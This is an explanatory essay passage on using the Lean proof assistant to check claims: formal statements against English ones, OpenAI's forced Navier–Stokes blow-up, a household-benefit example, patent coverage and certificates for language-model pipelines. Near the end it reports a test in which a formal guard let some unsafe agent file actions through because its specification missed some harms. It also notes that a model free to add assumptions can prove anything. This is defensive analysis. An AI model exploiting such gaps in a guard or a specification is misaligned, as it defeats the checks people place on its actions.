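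Claude's formalisation of the number theory paper includes a short file, `Paper.lean`, that contains only the formal versions of the paper's results. Another file checks at every build that these results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A reader can compare `Paper.lean` with the paper and skip the rest of the code. Comparator's challenge files serve the same purpose.

*Hilbert functions over the exterior algebra and f-vectors in higher rank III* (2026), a combinatorics paper, uses marks in the margin to show how far Lean has checked each result. A separate document pairs the printed results with their formal versions and records where the definitions differ. Some marks mean that the formal theorem assumes part of an earlier paper. The assumption is an explicit hypothesis of the theorem, so `#print axioms` does not list it, and a reader who checked only the axioms would think the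 theorem was unconditional. Naskręcki warns about such theorems in his own project, since they may be empty if nothing satisfies the hypothesis.

It is also safer to use a statement written before anyone had a proof to promote. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, it used the version already in Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. The official prize problem allows four possible answers, and OpenAI claimed two of them, both involving an external force on the fluid. The formal statement includes this force, which a headline such as "Navier–Stokes solved" leaves out.

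If no such statement exists, two groups can formalise the claim separately and prove their versions equivalent. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) mentions a Lean argument that relates OpenAI's and Anthropic's formal versions of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Trying to prove equivalence exposes any mistake that only one group made. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the formalisation is correct if both groups used similar models or copied the same ambiguous sentence.

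New definitions need as much scrutiny as new axioms. Lean accepts a new definition because it can't introduce a contradiction, but a wrong definition has much the same effect as a false axiom on someone who reads only its English name. `#print axioms` doesn't list definitions.

Formal Conjectures aims to accompany each new definition with theorems that test it. These tests and other basic facts make up 36 percent of the collection. To test a definition of "prime", one would prove that 2 and 7 are prime and that 0, 1 and 9 are not. The negative cases and the smallest values matter most, because default values and forgotten conditions usually cause trouble there.

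### Twelve statements instead of 249 pages

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page document, with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article on a company blog, points out that the release lists twelve main formal theorems. Someone checking whether the formal statements match the English ones therefore has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

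This is true of the proofs, which nobody has to read if the checkers are sound, but it underestimates the work on the statements. One of the results is that a non-sofic group exists. Roughly speaking, a group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. The formal theorem may fit on a line, but the reader can't tell what it means without knowing how the file defines "sofic". If that definition, like the one of odd coefficients, were accidentally so strict that nothing satisfied it, any group would be a counterexample and the proof would be trivial. A quick test would be to prove that every finite group is sofic.

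Other results in the release concern von Neumann algebras, entangled games and lattice problems, each with its own definitions. In a formal library, these definitions rest on others, and the definition of perfectoid spaces rested on more than 3,000. Nobody reads all of them, and readers seldom need to check those in Mathlib, because many people have used them to prove theorems that would fail if the definitions were wrong. Definitions written for the release have not been tested this way, so a reader has to examine each one or find theorems that show it has the intended meaning.

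Counting the new definitions that the twelve statements depend on would therefore give a better estimate of the work. Lean can list them automatically, since the elaborated statement records every definition it uses. For the Riemann hypothesis the list is empty, because Mathlib already has every definition needed. For a new result in a specialised field the list could be long, and an expert in graph theory would be little help with the definitions about von Neumann algebras.

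In the release's own metadata, noze found the review status "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI systems had compared the statements with the text before any outside mathematician did. After OpenAI's larger release in October, others began making such comparisons independently, for example in a review of statement fidelity called MathVet. The Calderón paper shows why the exact wording matters. The Calderón problem is to work out the electrical conductivity inside an object from measurements on its surface. OpenAI had released a Lean proof that such measurements do not always determine the conductivity if it may vary very irregularly from point to point. The later paper proves that they do determine it for a class of smooth conductivities that may depend on direction. Both are Lean theorems about "the Calderón problem", but they do not contradict each other because they cover different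 kinds of conductivity.

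## Can a proof assistant settle a claim made in ordinary language?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), but they disagree about whether it answers the right question, which a proof assistant's kernel cannot determine.

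### Four versions of one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is any external force. The condition div u = 0 means that the fluid does not compress. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which they call blowing up. Charles Fefferman wrote the official description of the prize problem in 2000. The current copy, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

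| | No force: a smooth solution always exists | Smooth force allowed: for some starting flow and force, no smooth solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid fills all of space | A | C |
| Fluid repeats periodically | B | D |

C is a weaker claim than the negation of A. If A were false, some flow would break down without any force, and C would follow, because zero is a smooth force. But a proof of C that uses a non-zero force leaves A open, and A and C could both be true.

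OpenAI proved C and D. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force within a bounded region. Its speed grows without limit as the time t approaches 1, while its energy stays bounded. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean. The code is public in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, with instructions for checking it with Comparator.

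Allowing a force makes the task easier in one respect, because one can choose the flow first and define f as whatever balances the equation. The simpler equation x′ = x² + f shows why this is still difficult. For x = 2/(1 − t), the force has to be −2/(1 − t)², which is infinite at t = 1, so the chosen force itself supplies the infinity. For x = 1/(1 − t) + (1 − t), both x′ and x² become infinite, but the infinite parts cancel and leave a force of −3 − (1 − t)², which is smooth even though x still blows up.

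OpenAI's flow is a spinning column of fluid that spirals inward and gets thinner. At time τ before the speed becomes infinite, the column's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2−h) and its speed to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a constant below 1/100. Multiplying the volume by the square of the speed gives an energy proportional to τ^(1/2−3h), which shrinks to zero even as the speed grows. Inside the column, the flow nearly satisfies the equation without an outside force. In a ring around the column, the force needed would become infinite, so the construction adds rapid ripples there. Their average effect on the fluid's momentum replaces the infinite part of the force, and further corrections make the remaining force smooth.

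### Has anyone solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

Many specialists had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the prize problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not".

A paper from 17 September strengthened his case. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) studied flows that share two features with OpenAI's: the flow's average around the axis grows no faster than certain rates, and the flow is exactly symmetric about the axis in a small core. They proved that such a flow cannot blow up at the expected point if the force is real-analytic and its first two spatial derivatives stay bounded.

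A real-analytic function equals its power series near every point, so if it is zero throughout one small region, it is zero everywhere. A function that is only smooth can be zero in one region and rise gently in another, as OpenAI's force does.

The proof uses the fact that a real-analytic force makes the velocity real-analytic in space too. Rotating the flow about its axis and subtracting the result from the original gives a difference that is zero in the core, where the flow is symmetric, and so by rigidity is zero everywhere. The flow must then be symmetric everywhere, which rules out OpenAI's ripples, since they vary around the axis. The rest of the paper proves that a symmetric flow with these growth rates stays finite. A zero force is also real-analytic, so the argument still applies if the force is removed near the singular point.

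The theorem is narrower than Howlett's report of it, which says that OpenAI's method can never solve the full problem and needs a force unlike anything in the real world. The theorem doesn't cover a flow whose core is only approximately symmetric, or an unforced blow-up of some other kind. It also doesn't show that the force is physically unrealistic, because every smooth force of this kind has real-analytic ones arbitrarily close to it, and no measurement could tell them apart. Constantin and colleagues state that they have not verified OpenAI's construction, whose properties they took from the company's manuscript.

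The case for counting the result as a solution starts with the official text. Fefferman wrote that the four options gave solvers some leeway "while retaining the heart of the problem", so he included option C deliberately. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, he said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) judges a solution against the official description and allows a resolution in either direction. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

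There is also a physical argument for the forced approach. Diego Córdoba, who developed it with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, points out that every known fluid is under some external force. This is true, but gravity, the most familiar such force, gives the argument little support. Uniform gravity only changes the pressure, so it cannot cause a blowup that would not have happened anyway.

Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, offer a better reply to the complaint that the force is contrived. They prove that, for a fluid starting at rest, an arbitrarily small change to any smooth force can cause a blow-up by any chosen time. But the change is small only in a weak sense, as shrinking OpenAI's flow shows. A copy R times smaller develops R² times faster and needs a force R³ times as strong. The force acts on 1/R³ of the volume, so its size at each moment, measured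 by the square root of its summed squares, grows by R³/R^(3/2) = R^(3/2). It lasts for 1/R² of the time, so its total over time is multiplied by R^(3/2)/R² = 1/√R, which falls as R grows even though the force gets stronger.

With R = 10,000, the force is a trillion times as strong at its peak but a hundred times smaller by this measure. The advantage soon disappears if the measure also accounts for how sharply the force varies in space. The result therefore shows that forces causing a blow-up are everywhere, if a tiny, brief and extremely violent disturbance counts as small.

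People directed the model to the forced version of the problem, although Howlett also suggests that the model found a loophole in the question. OpenAI assigned the forced and unforced versions to separate groups of agents, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked on the forced version for years.

Silvestre and Fefferman can both be right, because they mean different things by "the problem". Reporting that OpenAI proved option C avoids the dispute. Silvestre's remark dates from September. In November, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported a claimed solution to a three-dimensional Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody outside the team behind it had yet checked the solution.

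### A benefit claim as a theorem

In the Navier–Stokes case, one can replace the ambiguous phrase with one of four exact statements, but a claim about a person or a product also depends on facts that logic cannot establish.

Suppose a household can receive a benefit if its yearly income is at most 15,000 plus 5,000 for each member. Ana earns 22,000 and lives with her young son and her brother, who earns 14,000 and buys his own food. A language model reads her documents and concludes that she qualifies. In Lean, its argument might become:

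```lean
structure Household where
  members : Nat
  income : Nat

def incomeLimit (h : Household) : Nat :=
  15000 + 5000 * h.members

def Qualifies (h : Household) : Prop :=
  h.income ≤ incomeLimit h

theorem ana_qualifies (h : Household)
    (size : h.members = 2)
    (earned : h.income = 22000) :
    Qualifies h := by
  unfold Qualifies incomeLimit
  omega
```

Despite its name, the theorem is not about Ana. In English, it is that if a household has two members, and if its income is 22,000, then it meets the condition written in the file. The kernel checked the "then". Everything else in the model's conclusion needs support from elsewhere:

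| Part of the claim | Where it appears | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is 15,000 plus 5,000 per member | `incomeLimit` | Somebody compared the definition with the regulation |
| Ana's household has two members | `size` | The facts about who lives there, and a reading of "household" |
| Its income is 22,000 | `earned` | Payslips, and the person or model that read them |
| 22,000 is within the limit for two people | The proof | The kernel |

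The second row decides the case. If the brother belongs to the household, it has three members, an income of 36,000 and a limit of 30,000. Lean accepts the opposite conclusion just as readily:

```lean
theorem ana_does_not_qualify (h : Household)
    (size : h.members = 3)
    (earned : h.income = 36000) :
    ¬ Qualifies h := by
  unfold Qualifies incomeLimit
  omega
```

The two theorems don't contradict each other, because no household satisfies the assumptions of both. Lean can't determine which theorem applies to Ana.

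The conditional form is still useful to whoever handles her application. The first proof also works if `earned` is weakened to `h.income ≤ 25000`, so if the brother does not count, an error of up to 3,000 in Ana's income would make no difference. Checking whether the brother counts is therefore a better use of time than checking her payslips again.

Writing the facts as hypotheses keeps them in view, since they are part of the theorem. One could declare them as axioms instead, and `#print axioms` would then list them. That is convenient when thousands of theorems use the same facts, but it is risky if the facts come from records that disagree. Suppose a payslip gives Ana's income as 22,000 and a bank statement gives 23,000:

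```lean
example (income : Nat)
    (payslip : income = 22000)
    (bank : income = 23000) :
    2 + 2 = 5 := by omega
```

The two figures contradict each other, so any statement can be proved from them. A person would treat the difference as a minor discrepancy, but if a file adopted both figures as axioms, a model could prove that Ana qualifies, that she doesn't, or that she is owed a million.

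### Patents

Patent law looks well suited to formal checking. A patent claim lists the features, called limitations, that define an invention, and a product literally infringes the claim only if it has all of them. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system that divides the analysis between machine learning and Lean.

The machine-learning part splits the claim into limitations, looks for matching passages in documents about the product, and gives each match a score between 0 and 1. Lean takes these unproved scores as given, carries them through a graph that records which limitations depend on which, and computes a weighted average called coverage. Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which gets the arithmetic right whatever figures the user enters.

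Lean's kernel has checked that the example's graph contains no cycles, that coverage always lies between 0 and 100 percent, and that the number on a certificate equals the intended weighted average. Coverage is the core of one of the five uses the paper describes. The correctness arguments for the other four, which include deciding whether a company is free to sell a product, are still informal sketches.

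The paper's only test used an invented claim about a memory module, with 15 items in its graph. There was no real product or court ruling to compare the answer with, so the paper has no accuracy figure. It demonstrates that one can build such a system.

A correct coverage figure could also mislead. Suppose a patent claim has ten equally important limitations, none of which depends on another, and a product has nine of them. Lean can prove that the coverage is 90 percent, but the product does not literally infringe the claim, because the law requires all ten. A reader who took 90 percent for the chance of losing in court would be wrong, even though the proof is correct.

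### Certificates around a language model

A month later, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) extended the approach to systems that look up documents, answer questions or operate a computer. Koomullil attempts only computational verification, which shows that a calculation is right for the given inputs. He distinguishes this from semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis or a legal brief is right.

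One of Koomullil's examples is a medical system that reports 95 percent support for a recommendation. The system has also retrieved the drug's official label, which contradicts the recommendation's claim about the patient's kidney function. Averaging the supporting evidence hides that contradiction. Koomullil's certificate instead classifies each claim by whether the documents support it, contradict it, do both or do neither. The system withholds the answer if too much of it is contradicted or contested. This also deals with the conflicting records in Ana's case, because the certificate marks a disputed figure as disputed instead of turning it into two incompatible axioms.

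The Lean code has 46 audited declarations. Seventeen use no axioms at all, and the other 29 use at most Lean's standard three and some declared assumptions. Koomullil expects five of these assumptions to remain permanently unproved:

- two pieces of text mean the same thing
- a passage supports or contradicts a claim
- the system has divided an answer correctly into separate claims
- a step of reasoning deserves its confidence score
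- the samples used in a statistical estimate are independent and come from the same source

The first four are judgements by a model or a person. They appear in the code as named axioms, so an auditor can list the ones a given certificate relies on.

Koomullil tested three kinds of certificate:

| What the certificate is about | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether documents contradict an answer | Questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, with contradictions inserted | Caught every inserted contradiction, with a false-block rate of 6.4% |
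| Whether rewording a text disturbs a document search | Short, deliberately difficult queries, and long paragraphs | The required condition held for 20–30% of the queries and 98–100% of the paragraphs |
| Whether an agent's action is safe | File operations in an isolated test system, with unsafe ones inserted | Blocked 67% of the unsafe actions; a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% |

The first result looks impressive next to a simpler method based on text similarity, which had to wrongly block 26.6 percent to catch every contradiction. However, Koomullil had revised his hypotheses over several versions before this run, and contradictions that an experimenter inserts may be easier to spot than those a model produces by itself. The certificate also can't detect a false claim when the retrieved documents contain the same error.

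The second test concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that many search systems use to represent text. An embedding should move further when an edit changes the meaning of a text than when it doesn't. Lean can check this for a given list of edits, but someone has to decide which edits preserve the meaning. The condition was false for most of the short queries. Their certificates were still correct, because a certificate records the measured difference whether or not it is favourable. Koomullil thinks the test supports using the method only on the long paragraphs, so reporting only that the certificates were correct would be misleading.

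The third test missed its target of 95 percent. Lean checked the actions correctly, but the conditions in the file left out some ways of doing damage, so some unsafe actions satisfied every condition and got through. This is another example of a weak specification, here in the kind of guard that people have proposed putting between a model and the outside world.

Koomullil also gives a formula for how much disturbance a chain of components can tolerate. Each component has a margin m, the largest change in its input that leaves its decision the same, and a gain g, the most it can magnify a change before passing it on. The chain tolerates the smallest of m₁, m₂/g₁, m₃/(g₁g₂) and so on. If the first component has a margin of 0.10 and a gain of 3, and the second has a margin of 0.06, the limit is 0.02, the smaller of 0.10 and 0.06/3. The second component fails first, even though it would tolerate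 0.06 if tested alone. The compiled Lean code covers two components, and the extension to longer chains is so far only specified. Again, somebody has to measure or derive the margins and gains.

### Checking reasoning step by step

Researchers have tried to check a model's explanation of its answer one step at a time. In 2025 Chengwu Liu and colleagues presented Safe, which states the mathematical claim behind each step in Lean and then tries to prove it. They also published a benchmark of 30,809 such statements. A year earlier, Jin Peng Zhou and colleagues had used Isabelle to check whole solutions. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the system preferred answers whose formal translation it could prove. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this beat a simple vote among the solutions by more than 12 percent.

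A prover may confirm a step, refute it or fail to do either. Suppose an explanation has 20 steps, of which Lean confirms 12, refutes one and leaves seven undecided. Then 92 percent of the decided steps are correct, but Lean decided only 65 percent of the steps, and the undecided ones are probably not typical. Routine arithmetic is easy to formalise, while the step where a model is most likely to go wrong may be hard to formalise.

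Coverage matters even more when a system removes whatever it cannot certify. One operation in Koomullil's system reduces an answer to the most valuable part that passes all the checks. Everything that remains is therefore certified, even if the operation has deleted nearly the whole answer.

Checking an argument requires proving each step from the earlier ones, as in an ordinary formal proof. Confirming each step separately is not enough. For example, "7 is prime" and "12 is even" are both true, but neither follows from the other.

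Outside mathematics, translating an argument into Lean often exposes a missing premise. Suppose a model writes that Ana's brother buys his own food, so he is not part of her household. Lean cannot derive the second half from the first. The proof works only after somebody adds the assumption that people who buy their own food form separate households. The regulation may or may not say this, but someone can now check. However, if the same model can add any assumptions it needs, it can always finish the proof, in the worst case by assuming the conclusion.

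### Agreement, measurement and judgement

For some claims, people can agree to treat the formal version as authoritative. One example is a company's rules about who may open which file. Koomullil notes that Amazon uses Lean to verify the formal definition of Cedar, a language for writing such rules. If a company adopts Cedar, a user has permission exactly when the Cedar policy grants it, and no English text overrides the policy. A government could likewise enact a formal definition of its benefit rule, and the Clay Institute could have published its four options in Lean. Publishing them in Lean would have removed any doubt about whether a proof met the official conditions, but mathematicians could still think the institute had chosen the wrong conditions.

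People cannot establish a measurement by agreeing on it. Ana's income depends on what her employer paid her, and a patient's kidney function depends on the patient's body. A formal check can still account for uncertainty in a measurement. If a drug requires kidney function of at least 30, and a patient's reading of 22 could be wrong by up to 5, then the true value is at most 27 and the patient should not have the drug. Lean can prove this for every possible true value at once, but someone who knows the instrument has to supply the error bound of 5.

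Judgements are harder, because there may be no true value to approach. Two officials can know everything about Ana's kitchen and still disagree about whether her brother belongs to the household. But if they both accept the two theorems, they must disagree about one of the listed assumptions, and they can see which. An appeal court could then decide that point alone. For a claim such as "this answer is harmless", the judgement is nearly the whole claim, so a theorem that assumed it would prove very little else.

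In each of these cases, uncertainty about the assumptions carries over to the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion rests on five assumptions, each 90 percent likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If they are related in some unknown way, it could be as low as 50 percent. The conclusion could be more likely than that, since it might be true for other reasons, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Checking the proof with a proof assistant almost eliminates the risk of a mistake in the deduction, but the deduction in Ana's case was a single addition that was never in doubt.
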